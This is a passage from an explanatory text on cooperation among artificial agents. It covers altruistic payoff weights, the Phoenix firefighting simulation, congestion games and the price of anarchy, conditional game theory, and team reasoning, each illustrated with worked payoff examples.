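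Alexander Peysakhovich and Adam Lerer found a similar effect in 2017 with reinforcement learning, in which agents learn by trial and error from rewards. In games where cooperation is best for everyone but risky for an agent that cooperates alone, making even one agent care about its partner's reward raised the chance that they would learn to cooperate. In 2018 Edward Hughes and colleagues penalised agents for earning more or less than others, which helped groups to look after a shared resource in simulated games. This penalty gives equality a value of its own, unlike a weighted sum of rewards. In 2020 Kevin McKee and colleagues gave agents different target balances between their own rewards and other agents'. They found that agents trained in mixed groups did particularly well compared with agents trained in uniform ones.

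In the two-task game, suppose the other agent chooses A. Choosing A too is worth 5 + 5α and choosing B is worth 4 + 10α, so B is better when α is above 0.2. If the other agent chooses B, A is always better, because A is worth 10 + 4α and B is worth 2 + 2α. Two agents with weights above 0.2 therefore have two equilibria. In each, they divide the tasks and get the highest group payoff, 14.

Neither agent can tell from this which of them should take B. If α is below 1, each would rather take A and leave B to the other. If α is above 1, each would rather take B so that the other can have A. If α equals 1, each is equally happy with either division, so their interests no longer conflict, but they still have to coordinate on one.

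Unequal weights solve this problem. If one agent is selfish, it chooses A whatever the other does. If its partner knows this and has a weight above 0.2, the partner chooses B, and the group gets 14. The agents coordinate because they differ, much as Riedl's number-guessing agents did better with distinct personas. But the partner always gets 4, while the selfish agent gets 10.

Weighted concern doesn't change the best choice in the matching game, because it multiplies every payoff by the same factor, 1 + α. Altruistic agents need just as much confidence in each other as selfish ones do before they choose High.

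### Fire chiefs with bulldozers

Hogg and Jennings tested different weights in Phoenix, a simulation of firefighting in a park. Each of six agents is the fire chief of one area and controls one, two or three bulldozers. No fire requires more than three. When a fire breaks out, the chief either fights it with the bulldozers it has or asks another chief to lend it more. Asking takes time, the other chief may refuse, and a chief that lends a bulldozer is less able to fight a fire in its own area. An agent's payoff depends on how much land it loses, and the group payoff depends on how much land the whole park loses.

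Each agent multiplied its own expected payoff by one weight and the sum of the others' expected payoffs by a second weight. It had to estimate the others' payoffs from its dealings with them. Dividing the second weight by the first gives the equivalent value of α.

| Type of agent | Weight on own payoff | Weight on others' payoffs | Equivalent α |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Selfish tendency | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1/3 |
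| Balanced | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Social tendency | 0.25 | 0.75 | 3 |
| Selfless | 0 | 1 | No limit |

Selfish agents asked for bulldozers but never lent any, while selfless agents lent them whenever they could but did not ask for them. Each run had two to six fires, and Hogg and Jennings averaged the results over 12 runs.

When all six agents were of the same type, groups of balanced agents lost the least land. This is unsurprising, because a balanced agent tries to maximise the same total that Hogg and Jennings used to measure the group. Groups of selfless agents lost more land than groups of balanced agents or agents with a social tendency, because selfless agents were willing to lend bulldozers but not to ask for them, and so missed chances to borrow. They still did better than the two selfish types, which wasted time on requests that others refused.

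Agents with a social tendency did well as a group but very badly individually when bulldozers were scarce. Hogg and Jennings suggest that scarcity made a borrowed bulldozer so valuable that these agents asked for one despite their concern for others, while potential lenders judged that they would lose too much by lending. This explanation is hard to reconcile with agents that give others three times the weight they give themselves. The individual results also come from one sample agent, so they are weaker evidence than the results for the park.

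Hogg and Jennings then made 25%, 50% or 75% of the agents selfish. The selfless agents' results quickly got worse as the number of selfish agents rose. Balanced agents' results fell less, because they also cared about their own land and did not lend bulldozers that they needed more themselves. But a few selfish agents improved the overall result of a selfless group, because they asked for the bulldozers that the others were willing to lend, and the bulldozers went where they were useful. With more selfish agents, there were too few lenders and the benefit disappeared. As in the two-task game, a mixture of attitudes can lead agents to take different roles when goodwill shared equally by all of them does not.

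In a further experiment, a control program set the weight an agent gave to others' payoffs according to how many bulldozers the agent had, how serious the fire was, what the weather was like and which chiefs the agent had already asked. In some settings, an individual agent did almost 50% better than agents with fixed weights. Adjusting the weight was not the only cause of this improvement, because the program also chose which chiefs to ask and whose payoffs to count. Counting fewer chiefs' payoffs made deciding faster, so the agent could start fighting the fire sooner.

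Agents did better still when they learned from experience which chiefs were likely to lend. Learning was of little use to a single adaptive agent among five selfish ones, since it had nobody to borrow from.

### When concern keeps a group in a bad equilibrium

Hogg and Jennings's results suggest that equal concern is a good default, but research on congestion games gives a reason for caution. In a congestion game, each agent chooses one or more resources, such as the roads that make up a route, and the cost of using a resource rises with the number of agents using it. In the linear version, each additional user adds the same amount to the cost. An agent with weighted concern minimises its own cost plus α times the others' costs.

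Researchers measure how bad an equilibrium can be by the price of anarchy, the ratio of the total cost in the worst equilibrium to the lowest total cost possible. For selfish agents in linear congestion games, the ratio can be as high as 5/2. Caragiannis, Kaklamanis and colleagues (2010), in *The Impact of Altruism on the Efficiency of Atomic Congestion Games*, proved that concern for others raises it. Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues (2011), in *The Robust Price of Anarchy of Altruistic Games*, express their result as

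(5 + 4α)/(2 + α)

for weights from 0 to 1. The worst-case ratio is therefore 5/2 for selfish agents and 3 for agents with equal concern. For larger weights, a formula in Bilò (2013), in *On Linear Congestion Games with Altruistic Social Context*, works out at 2 + α, which has no upper limit.

Concern for other agents' payoffs can do harm, as in the following example. Two warehouse robots each have a lane close to their starting point. A lane takes 2 minutes if one robot uses it and 4 minutes each if both do. A robot can also use the other's lane, but the detour adds 3 minutes. The best arrangement is for each robot to use its own lane, for a total of 4 minutes. Suppose instead that each has started using the other's lane, so that both take 5 minutes and the total is 10.

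A selfish robot that moves back to its own lane has to share it but avoids the detour, so it takes 4 minutes instead of 5. The other robot now takes 7 minutes, so it moves back to its own lane too, and the two selfish robots reach the best arrangement. A robot with equal concern stays where it is, because moving would save it 1 minute but delay the other robot by 2. If the other robot has equal concern too, it also stays, and both keep making pointless detours. With a detour of 4 minutes, the total in this equilibrium would be 12 minutes, three times the best possible total.

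Both robots would gain if they moved together, but each considers only what happens if it moves alone. Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues explain that an altruistic agent "accepts more states as 'stable'" because it cares about those whom its move would affect. The additional stable states can include very bad ones, but also very good ones, so the best equilibrium tends to improve as concern for others increases. When agents care about others' costs as much as their own, the arrangement with the lowest total cost is always an equilibrium, since no agent can lower the total by changing it.

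Concern for others does even more harm when agents share a fixed cost. Suppose ten agents split the cost of a server that costs 100, so each pays 10, and another server that would serve them all equally well costs 5. A selfish agent switches, since it would pay at most 5 even as the only user. An agent with equal concern for everyone stays, because switching alone would raise the total cost from 100 to 105. If all ten have equal concern, staying is therefore an equilibrium, and it becomes worse relative to switching together as the price of the other server falls.

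Concern helps in games where each agent chooses a single resource and all agents have the same options, as when identical robots each pick one of several charging stations. In these games, equal concern lowers the ratio for the worst equilibrium from 4/3 to 1, so every equilibrium is optimal. The total cost depends only on how many robots use each station, and each additional robot at a station adds more to it than the last. If a better arrangement exists, moving a single robot from a crowded station to a less crowded one will therefore lower the total. Unlike the pair in the wrong lanes, the robots cannot get stuck in a position that only a joint move would improve.

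| Highest possible ratio to the lowest total cost | α = 0 | α = 1/2 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear congestion games, worst equilibrium | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3 |
| Linear congestion games, best equilibrium (upper bound) | 2 | 1.33 | 1 |
| One resource each from the same options, worst equilibrium | 1.33 | 1.14 | 1 |
| Sharing fixed costs among n agents, worst equilibrium | n | 2n | No limit |

Even in the charging-station case, too much concern for others is harmful. Bilò's figures imply that the worst-case ratio rises again once α exceeds 1, and is worse than for selfish agents once α exceeds 7/3. Altruism helps even if only some of the agents are altruistic. If half of them care only about the total and the other half only about themselves, the ratio is at most 1.2. Concern for others also helps in traffic models with so many agents that each one's effect is negligible.

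These ratios are for the worst equilibrium in the worst game of each kind, so they do not predict what a typical group will do. A designer can keep the robots out of the trap by starting them in the right lanes or by letting them agree to move together.

Further problems arise when concern varies from one pair of agents to another. Bilò shows that if no agent cares more about another than about itself, the worst-case ratio in linear congestion games is 17/3, or about 5.7. If each pair's concern is also equally strong in both directions, an equilibrium without randomised choices always exists. If either condition fails, some games with only three agents have no such equilibrium. When costs do not rise linearly, Hoefer and Skopalik find in *Altruism in Atomic Congestion Games* that these equilibria are often absent even if each agent balances only its own cost against the total. Agents that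 take turns improving their choices may then never stop changing them.

### Exploitation

A concerned agent may also meet partners who take advantage of it. Suppose an agent with equal concern plays the dilemma game and thinks the other agent is equally likely to cooperate or defect. It cooperates, but the other agent is selfish and defects. The concerned agent gets −3 and the selfish one gets 4. Their group payoff is 1, less than the 2 they would have got from mutual defection, so the mistake hurts the group as well as the agent that made it.

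The agent could have avoided this with better information, because an agent with equal concern defects when it knows its partner will defect. In this game, only an agent that gives its partner's payoff a weight above 4/3 cooperates with a known defector. The balanced fire chiefs were similarly protected because they refused loans when their own loss would have exceeded the borrower's gain.

Better information doesn't prevent exploitation in the two-task game. An agent with equal concern that knows its partner is selfish takes task B and gets 4 every time, while its partner gets 10. A firm that owns both robots has no reason to object, since the group payoff is as high as it can be. But if two firms own one robot each and the robots can recognise each other's type, both firms have a reason to build selfish robots. A selfish robot earns 5 against another selfish robot, where a concerned one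 would earn 4, and it earns 10, the highest possible payoff, against a concerned robot. Both firms therefore build selfish robots, which both choose A and earn 5 each, as in the original outcome.

An agent that deals with others repeatedly can benefit from giving weight to their payoffs. Glass and Grosz (2003) design agents that sometimes accept a loss because doing so helps make their society better off, which benefits them in the long run. In their earlier experiments, which Hogg and Jennings describe, agents weighed the value of a task against "brownie points" for keeping group commitments. Agents that balanced the two did better than those that put the group far ahead. Because the benefit comes later, this kind of concern gives an agent no reason to make a sacrifice for a partner in a single encounter with no later consequences.

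### Comparing payoffs

An agent can add another's payoff to its own only if the two numbers measure the same thing on the same scale. Suppose an agent in the dilemma game gives the other agent's payoff a weight of 0.1, which is too low for it ever to cooperate. If the other agent's designer records payoffs in units half as large, that agent's numbers double. The effective weight is now 0.2, and mutual cooperation becomes an equilibrium, although the outcomes are the same.

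The same difficulty affects Harsanyi's theorem. *Observable Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* by Mononen describes the long-standing criticism that the theorem's weights mean little because nobody can separate them from the scale of each person's utility. Doubling a person's utilities and halving their weight leaves the weighted sum unchanged. Mononen shows that one can often identify the weights and utilities separately, but only by departing from the expected-utility theory Harsanyi relied on.

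A single designer can easily solve this problem by measuring every agent's payoff in the same unit. Hogg and Jennings assumed that their fire chiefs' payoffs were comparable, which was reasonable because all six measured them in lost land. The designer of a delivery fleet could count parcels or minutes for every robot. Choosing the unit still involves a judgement about what matters, since counting minutes treats an hour's delay to a box of medicine the same as an hour's delay to a box of books, even if the medicine is needed more urgently.

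Agents with different designers may have no common unit for comparing payoffs, and they also have a reason to exaggerate their own. A fire chief that claimed to value every acre ten times as much as its neighbours did would get more bulldozers from chiefs that believed it. Hogg and Jennings avoided relying on such claims by having their agents estimate one another's payoffs, but they expected the calculations to become impractical in most cases for groups of hundreds or thousands of agents.

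### Concern and commitment

The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen objected to a different feature of this kind of theory. *Rational Fools* (Sen 1977) distinguishes three motives, which *Symposium on Rationality and Commitment* (Peter and Schmid 2005) lists as narrow self-interest, sympathy and commitment. If knowing that others are being tortured makes you sick, and you act for that reason, you act from sympathy. If it does not make you personally worse off, but you think torture is wrong and are ready to do something to stop it, you act from commitment. Sen regards action from sympathy as egoistic in an important sense, because the other person's suffering affects your own welfare. Commitment can lead people to choose an option that is worse for them by their own standards.

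Weighted concern loosely resembles sympathy, since the other agent's payoff becomes part of what an agent maximises. But Mark Peacock argues that even Sen's sympathy does not fit straightforwardly into the orthodox theory of rational choice, and that altruism can belong with either sympathy or commitment, depending on how we define it. A delivery robot also has no feelings to relieve, so it makes little sense to ask whether it helps others for its own sake.

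The distinction still matters for how an agent chooses. Suppose two agents with equal concern pledge to cooperate in the dilemma game, and one then receives a report that makes it 90% sure the other will break the pledge. Cooperating now gives an expected group payoff of 1.5 and defecting gives 1.9, so concern for the group leads the agent to defect. A committed agent would cooperate because it had pledged to. Keeping the pledge lowers the group payoff from 2 to 1 if the report is true, but raises it from 1 to 6 if the report is false. If each agent knows that the other will keep its pledge whatever it hears, neither has any reason to believe such a report.

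## Preferences that depend on what others prefer

An agent with weighted concern adds one fixed set of payoffs to another. Stirling and his colleagues propose instead that some of an agent's preferences depend on what others want, for example "if you most want task A, I would rather do task B". Archibald and colleagues call these conditional preferences. An agent can specify them before it knows what the other agent wants, and without promising to help in every case.

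*Team Agency and Conditional Games* (Hofmeyr and Ross, 2019) gives the example of a company board deciding on a risky takeover. If the chair sends out the analysis before the meeting, the directors may arrive with settled views and defend them. If they first see it at the meeting, they may watch one another's reactions while they make up their minds, and the vote may turn out differently.

Conditional preferences let an agent be selectively generous. Archibald and colleagues distinguish categorical altruism, always giving way, from conditional altruism, giving way only if the other agent wants to take up the offer. A conditionally altruistic robot would leave task A to its partner if the partner wanted that task most, but would do task A itself if the partner preferred task B.

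### Four axioms and a theorem

Archibald and colleagues start from four axioms, which apply to any part of a group, including a single agent:

1. One part of the group may make its preferences depend on another part's preferences.
2. If the group as a whole has preferences, they must arise from interactions between its parts.
3. If there is more than one way to frame the same information, every framing must lead to the same decisions.
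4. No part of the group has to sacrifice its own welfare in every situation for the group to benefit.

They base their objection to a group payoff imposed from outside on the second axiom. Under the third, it must not matter whether the designer describes Alice's preferences as depending on Bob's or Bob's as depending on Alice's. The fourth is weak because it requires only that each agent could sometimes get its way.

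From these axioms they derive what they call the sociality theorem, which states that such preferences must obey the rules of probability. An agent's values for its options cannot be negative and must add up to 1. Suppose Bob's value for option y is p(y), and Alice's value for option x, if Bob most wants y, is p(x | y). Their joint value for the pair is then given by the product rule:

p(x, y) = p(x | y) · p(y)

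To find Alice's own value for x, we add up p(x, y) over everything Bob might want.

In the matching game, suppose Bob puts 0.6 on High and 0.4 on Low. Alice puts 0.9 on whichever option he prefers and 0.1 on the other.

| | Bob most wants High | Bob most wants Low | Alice's own value |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Alice prefers High** | 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 | 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04 | 0.58 |
| **Alice prefers Low** | 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06 | 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36 | 0.42 |

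These numbers measure strength of preference, although they follow the arithmetic of probability. Alice prefers High because 0.58 is more than 0.42, and if she acts on that preference she chooses High every time, not 58% of the time. The joint value of 0.54 means that both choosing High fits the two agents' preferences, taken together, better than any other combination. It is not a payoff, since each agent still gets 2 if both choose High.

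The result also depends on Bob's preference. If he put 0.6 on Low, Alice's value for High would be 0.42, and both would choose Low. Her conditional preference makes her match him, but the axioms don't require him to favour the better option.

One-way influence is more useful in the two-task game. Suppose the first agent puts 0.9 on task A, and the second puts all its weight on whichever task the first wants less. The second agent's value for task B is then 0.9, so the agents divide the tasks and the group payoff is 14. Unlike equal concern, this settles who takes task B, because the designer has decided which agent follows the other.

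### Why preferences should add up like probabilities

To prove the theorem, Archibald and colleagues consider three parts of a group. Combining the first two and then adding the third must give the same result as combining the last two and then adding the first. If F is the rule for combining values, this means that

F(F(x, y), z) = F(x, F(y, z))

The physicist Richard Cox used this equation in 1946 to derive the rules of probability. If F is smooth, the solutions satisfy f(F(x, y)) = f(x) · f(y) for some increasing function f. Setting f(x) = x makes F multiplication, which gives the product rule.

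Addition satisfies the equation too, since (x + y) + z = x + (y + z), and setting f(x) = eˣ gives that rule. Archibald and colleagues reply that the choice of f makes no difference, because the rescaled values will still multiply. But a designer has to write down numbers for the agents' preferences, and the axioms do not determine which scale to use.

The requirement that values add up to 1 is also harder to justify for preferences than for probabilities. The probabilities of competing hypotheses add up to 1 because exactly one is true, but an agent can like all of its options or none of them. Stirling treats the requirement as harmless because adding a constant to all of an agent's payoffs, or multiplying them all by a positive number, leaves the agent's own preferences unchanged. However, these changes can alter the preferences of another agent that it influences.

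Suppose Bob's payoffs are 2 for High and 1 for Low, which become 2/3 and 1/3 when divided by their sum. Alice values High at 0.7 if Bob most wants High and at 0.2 if he most wants Low. Weighting these values by Bob's converted payoffs gives High a value of 0.53 for Alice, so she chooses it. If we add 9 to both of Bob's payoffs, he still prefers High by the same margin, but his payoffs of 11 and 10 now become 0.52 and 0.48. Alice's value for High falls to 0.46, and she chooses Low. Archibald and colleagues accept that their utilities, unlike ordinary ones, depend on the scale and the zero point. A designer therefore needs a meaningful zero point as well as a common unit.

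The axiom about framing is more demanding than it looks. In the first example, Bob's preferences did not depend on Alice's, yet the probability rules imply that he puts 0.54/0.58, or 0.93, on High if Alice most wants High, but only 0.06/0.42, or 0.14, if she most wants Low. Such a reversal makes sense for evidence, since rain is evidence of wet streets and wet streets are evidence of rain, but influence can run in one direction only, as when a trainee copies a manager who takes no notice of trainees. Archibald and colleagues recognise that the axiom may fail if one party is "intransigent", but think it reasonable to assume that agents designed to cooperate are not. On this reading, the axiom requires agents to be responsive to one another as well as consistent.

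Stirling and Tummolini also give an argument based on gambling. A gambler whose odds violate the rules of probability can be led into bets that lose money whatever happens. They argue that this is mathematically equivalent to subjugation, in which whatever an agent most wants is bad for the group. They conclude that only preferences that obey the rules of probability prevent subjugation. This conclusion seems too strong, because if two agents' preferences do not depend on each other, adding up their values also prevents it. The total rises when one agent gets an option it prefers and the other's choice stays the same.

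### Keeping the options that are good enough

Archibald and colleagues do not have their agents maximise these values. They use a rule they call satisficing, a word that Herbert Simon introduced for stopping a search once further searching is no longer worth the cost. In their version, an agent scores each option once for how well it serves the goal and once for what it uses up. Each set of scores adds up to 1. The agent keeps option u if

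s(u) ≥ q · r(u)

where s(u) is the option's share of the benefits, r(u) is its share of the costs, and q sets how strict the agent is. Their example is a buyer with a choice of five cars, who counts performance and reliability as benefits and sets q to 1.

| Car | Share of benefits | Share of costs | Keep? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.133 | 0.067 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.267 | 0.333 | No |
| 3 | 0.200 | 0.133 | Yes |
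| 4 | 0.200 | 0.200 | Yes |
| 5 | 0.200 | 0.267 | No |

The buyer can then drop car 4, which costs more than car 3 and is no better. Someone who added up the scores for performance, reliability and affordability would choose car 3 and rate cars 1 and 2 as equals. Because the scores are shares, the rule compares the options only with one another. When q is 1, the rule always keeps at least one option, even if none is worth having.

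Agents in a group look for a joint action that is acceptable to each of them and by the group's joint values. If there is none, they can lower their values of q, which makes more options acceptable, until they find one or refuse to go lower. Archibald and colleagues prove that if the group is no stricter than an agent, every option acceptable to that agent belongs to at least one joint action acceptable to the group. The agents may still fail to agree, because another agent may reject its own part in that action.

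They apply the rule to the Ultimatum game, in which a proposer offers a responder a share of a sum of money. If the responder refuses, neither gets anything. Standard theory predicts that the proposer will offer as little as possible and the responder will accept, but people tend to make fair offers and refuse unfair ones. In the simplified version, the proposer can make only a high or a low offer. A number τ between 0 and 1 measures the proposer's greed, and δ measures how easily an unfair offer offends the responder. When q is 1, the proposer makes the low offer if τ > 1/(2 − δ), and the responder refuses if τ > 1/(2δ).

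| Greed τ | Indignation δ | Offer | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | High | Accept |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | Low | Accept |
| 0.8 | 0.9 | High | Refuse |
| 0.95 | 0.9 | Low | Refuse |

The model can therefore produce fair offers and angry refusals, but Archibald and colleagues do not claim that it represents how people behave. In the third row, the responder oddly refuses a high offer even though its conditional preferences put full weight on accepting one. It refuses because its overall value averages over the offers the proposer might have preferred to make. Archibald and colleagues attribute this to unreasonable indignation, but a responder that has already seen the offer could use its conditional preference and accept.

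In Archibald and colleagues' other application, agents had to visit every point in randomly generated networks of 100 points while staying in radio contact. Efficiency was measured against an extensive search by a single agent, with that agent's visits divided equally among the team. Over ten networks, efficiency averaged 92% for one satisficing agent, 71% for three and 56% for five. Larger teams revisited more points because their members started in the same place and had to stay within range. An agent sometimes returned to points the team had already visited so that it could relay messages between two others, although it had no rule requiring this.

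This experiment does not test conditional preferences, because the search agents had none. Archibald and colleagues instead scored the group as a whole, rewarding it for reaching new points and ruling out any joint move that broke contact. Imposing a designer's goal on the group violates the second axiom, and the ban on breaking contact probably explains much of the relaying. The experiment also had no comparison teams that used a different method.

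### Influence networks

Starting in 2011, Stirling developed conditional preferences into conditional game theory. The agents form an influence network, in which an arrow from one agent to another means the second agent's preferences depend on the first's. Each hypothetical now concerns a whole joint outcome, such as "if you most want us both to keep left". Multiplying the agents' conditional values gives a value for every combination of wishes, which Stirling calls its concordance, or degree of harmony.

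Stirling and Tummolini illustrate this with two agents who approach a doorway from opposite sides. They can pass if both keep to their left or both keep to their right. If one wants both to keep left and the other wants both to keep right, they disagree about the side but agree that they should cooperate. Their preferences are more concordant than if one wanted both to keep left and the other wanted them to block each other.

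An agent controls only its own action, so Stirling draws individual decisions from the group model in two steps. He first calculates the group's value for each joint action by adding up the concordance of every combination of wishes in which each agent wants to do its own part. He then calculates a value for each agent's individual action by adding up the group's values for all the joint actions that include it. If each agent's best action is its part of the best joint action, the group has a consensus choice. Otherwise the agents may need to negotiate.

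In Stirling's example, three people buy a car together. The first chooses between a convertible and a sedan, the second between a domestic and a foreign make, and the third between red and green. The group's value is highest for a green domestic convertible, at 0.207, but the second buyer prefers a foreign make by 0.51 to 0.49, so there is no consensus choice. A negotiation procedure that sets minimum values for the group and each buyer leads to a green foreign convertible, which has a group value of 0.189.

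The designer has to specify 584 numbers, compared with 24 for ordinary payoffs, if the second buyer's preferences can depend on everything the first might want and the third buyer's on everything the other two might want. Stirling reduces the 584 to 20 by assuming that each buyer cares about only some features of the car and some of the others' wishes. The method is therefore practical only when most agents ignore most of what the others want.

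### Influence in both directions

The early theory did not allow cycles of influence, so if Bob influenced Alice, she could not influence him, even through a third agent. This restriction suits a hierarchy better than a pair of equals. *Modeling Norm-Governed Communities with Conditional Games* (Ross, Stirling and Tummolini, 2024) describes a later extension in which agents keep adjusting to one another until their preferences stop changing. The extension relies on a theorem about Markov chains. Under fairly mild conditions, the final preferences depend only on how the agents influence one another, not on their starting preferences.

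Mutual influence can undo what one-way influence achieved. Suppose Bob copies Alice with weight 0.9, just as she copies him. If Alice's value for High is a, Bob's becomes 0.9a + 0.1(1 − a) = 0.1 + 0.8a. Hers then becomes 0.1 + 0.8(0.1 + 0.8a) = 0.18 + 0.64a. Repeating these updates brings both values to 0.5, whatever the agents wanted at first, leaving both indifferent between High and Low. In the two-task game, two agents also end up indifferent if each puts weight 0.9 on the task the other does not want.

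A designer can avoid this by building in a bias. If each agent puts 0.9 on High when the other wants High, but only 0.8 on Low when the other wants Low, both values for High settle at two thirds, and the agents choose High because the designer favoured it.

Ross and colleagues simulated mutual influence in groups of four agents. Over 50 rounds, each agent contributed $50, $25 or nothing to a common pool, and the norm was to contribute $25. In one population, an agent followed the norm only if it was sensitive enough to it and the group's last average contribution had been exactly $25. The other population also had episodes of mutual influence, in which expecting others to comply could make an agent more sensitive to the norm. Over 100 games, mutual influence raised compliance from 126 instances to 4,653 under one setting, but only from 105 to 147 under another.

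Ross and colleagues chose the strength of this effect themselves. In both settings, expecting compliance tripled an agent's sensitivity when it considered giving $25, and the benefit disappeared as this multiplier fell towards 2.2. They present the simulation as a proof of concept and acknowledge that the theory is not useful for games played in turns if the solution depends on fixed preferences.

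### Measuring a group's ability to coordinate

When agents do not influence one another, each joint value is the product of their individual values. Stirling and Tummolini treat any departure from that product as a sign of social dependence. For example, when only Bob influences Alice, their joint value for both choosing High is 0.54, while the product of their individual values is 0.58 × 0.6 = 0.35. Stirling and Tummolini suggest that more dependence helps a group coordinate better.

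In *On the intrinsic coordinatability of network control systems*, Stirling (2014) uses Claude Shannon's information theory to define a measure of a system's inherent capacity to coordinate. For illustration, mutual information, a standard quantity in that theory, measures how strongly two agents' preferences depend on each other. It is zero when the preferences are independent, and at most 1 bit when each agent has two options. For Alice and Bob, it is 0.51 bits.

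Mutual information measures how strongly the agents' preferences are linked, but not whether the link suits the task, so a high figure does not mean that the agents will do well. If Alice put a weight of 0.9 on the opposite of whatever Bob wanted, the mutual information would still be 0.51 bits, but she would choose Low while he chose High. If Bob put all his weight on High, the mutual information would be zero, but Alice would follow him and each would get 2.

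### Where the preferences come from

A designer still has to decide which conditional preferences to give the agents. *A Framework for the Design and Synthesis of Coordinated Social Systems* (Stirling, Giraud-Carrier and Felin, 2012) derives them from social capital, which individuals build as they form relationships and exchange resources. Ross and colleagues emphasise mindshaping, in which people align their preferences and beliefs with one another's, as when a new employee adapts to a company's culture.

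These accounts are less helpful for two robots that have never met. Each robot needs some way to find out what the other wants, and a robot may gain by misreporting its own preferences. In the two-task game, a robot that always claims to want task A will get 10 whenever its partner defers to it.

### Conditional preferences, social preferences and teams

Economists already use models of social preferences, in which a person's payoffs include a concern for fairness or for other people. Stirling and Tummolini object that such preferences are still fixed in advance, whereas conditional preferences can change in response to others during the interaction. In *Coordinated Rational Choice*, Tummolini and Stirling (2018) also reply to the suggestion that people can coordinate only by adopting preferences beyond those of the individuals involved. They argue that individuals' own preferences are enough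 if those preferences can take the form of hypotheticals.

The difference from social preferences is smaller than this suggests. Once the agents have finished influencing one another, each has unconditional preferences, and the theory applies standard concepts such as Nash equilibrium to them. A designer who knew all the hypotheticals could work out the final payoffs and build them in directly. Hypotheticals are more useful when the designer does not know who the partner will be, because they let the same agent respond differently to different partners.

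Hofmeyr and Ross go further and claim that conditional games provide a general account of team agency, which means acting for a group's benefit. Team reasoning, in which agents work out what is best for the group and do their parts, would be a special case. They argue that people often act for a group without deliberating, and point out that children as young as 14 months join in others' projects without being offered a reward.

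In their model of the Prisoner's Dilemma, the first agent puts weight α₁ on mutual cooperation, β₁ on exploiting its partner and the rest on mutual defection. The second agent adopts the first's wish if that wish is for mutual cooperation or mutual defection, and otherwise uses its own weights, α₂ and β₂. Mutual defection is always an equilibrium, and mutual cooperation is one too if α₁ is greater than β₁. Suppose the first agent's weights are 0.6 for cooperation and 0.3 for exploitation, and the second's are 0.3 and 0.6. Once the first agent has influenced it, the second puts weight 0.69 on mutual cooperation and 0.18 on exploitation, so it is willing to cooperate.

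This works because the first agent, unlike a player in the dilemma game, already prefers cooperating to exploiting. If we set that game's worst payoff to zero and rescale the rest to add up to 1, mutual cooperation gets 0.35 and exploitation gets 0.41, so mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium. Hofmeyr and Ross acknowledge that an ordinary model of the cooperative behaviour would be an assurance game, in which each player wants to cooperate if the other does.

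They also state that whenever cooperation outweighs exploitation, mutual cooperation is best for the group. Their formulas guarantee this only if α₁ is at least one half. For example, if α₁ is 0.4, β₁ is 0.35 and α₂ is 0.4, the group's value is 0.4 for mutual cooperation and 0.46 for mutual defection.

Hofmeyr and Ross regard the matching game as the decisive test of a theory of team agency, and conclude that conditional game theory passes it. The group's value for both agents choosing High equals the first agent's weight on High, its value for both choosing Low equals the first agent's weight on Low, and its value for a mismatch is zero. High is therefore the consensus choice if the first agent gives it more weight than Low.

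Both-Low is still an equilibrium under the resulting payoffs. The model selects High only at the last step, which adds up the group's values for all the joint actions in which an agent chooses High and compares the sum with that for Low. This is arithmetically the same as assuming that the other agent is equally likely to choose High or Low. Hofmeyr and Ross themselves reject a similar assumption as an unconvincing explanation of why people choose High in such a simple game.

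## Reasoning as a member of a team

In the matching game, an individually rational agent should choose High only if it puts the probability of the other choosing High above one third, and individual rationality gives it no ground for that belief. Hofmeyr and Ross's model in effect assumes even odds, but Colman, Pulford and Lawrence (2014), in *Explaining Strategic Coordination*, explain why a rational player can't rely on that assumption. A first player who puts the chance of High at one half will conclude that High is the better choice. If the players have common knowledge of each other's rationality, the second player will reach the same conclusion and choose High for certain, so the first player's estimate was wrong. Starting from a higher probability doesn't help, because it assumes more of what the player is trying to establish.

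In 1988 Harsanyi and Selten made the missing step an axiom. Under their principle of payoff dominance, if one equilibrium gives every player a higher payoff than any other, rational players choose it. Colman and colleagues note that Harsanyi and Selten meant the principle as a temporary measure and admitted that it didn't explain why High seems so obviously right.

### From "I" to "we"

As Gold explains in *Team Reasoning*, Robert Sugden and Michael Bacharach separately developed a different answer, which changes the question each player asks. "What should I do?" leads in a circle, because each player's answer depends on the other's. "What should we do?" has an easy answer in the matching game, which is that both should choose High. Gold and Sugden (2007), in *Theories of Team Agency*, set out the argument from the viewpoint of one member of a group:

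1. I belong to this group.
2. It is common knowledge in the group that every member identifies with it.
3. It is common knowledge that every member wants the highest possible group payoff.
4. It is common knowledge that one combination of actions gives a higher group payoff than any other.

Therefore, I should do my part in that combination.

In team reasoning, an agent identifies with a group if it thinks of the group as a single unit acting for a single objective. In the matching game, the group does best when both agents choose High, with a group payoff of 4, so each agent chooses High. Each can then predict that the other will do its part, since the same premises lead the other to choose High, but the argument doesn't need this prediction as a starting point.

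In team reasoning, an agent ranks the possible combinations of actions by group payoff, picks the best one, and does its own part. *What Is Team Reasoning?* quotes much the same definition from Bacharach, in which someone who team reasons works out the best feasible combination for the whole team and "then does her part in it". In the dilemma game, the group payoff is 6 if both agents cooperate, 2 if both defect and 1 if only one cooperates, so team reasoners cooperate. If the group has only one member, team reasoning reduces to individual rationality.

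### Valuing the group and deciding as a group

Team reasoning makes two changes to individual rationality. Agents value the group payoff instead of their own, and they choose among combinations of actions instead of single actions. Weighted concern makes only the change in values. Two agents with equal concern in the dilemma game face these payoffs:

| Dilemma game with group payoffs | Cooperate | Defect |
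|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 6, 6 | 1, 1 |
| **Defect** | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |

Mutual defection is still an equilibrium. Gold and Sugden point out that a Prisoner's Dilemma with its payoffs changed in this way becomes a version of the matching game. The change in values removes the conflict of interest, but the agents still need the change in who decides if they are to settle on the better equilibrium. In the matching game itself, only the second change makes a difference.

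The same change would free the two altruistic warehouse robots that were stuck in each other's lanes because each considered only what would happen if it moved alone. If they reasoned as a team, they would compare the combinations of lanes they could use, find that using their own lanes is quicker, and both move.

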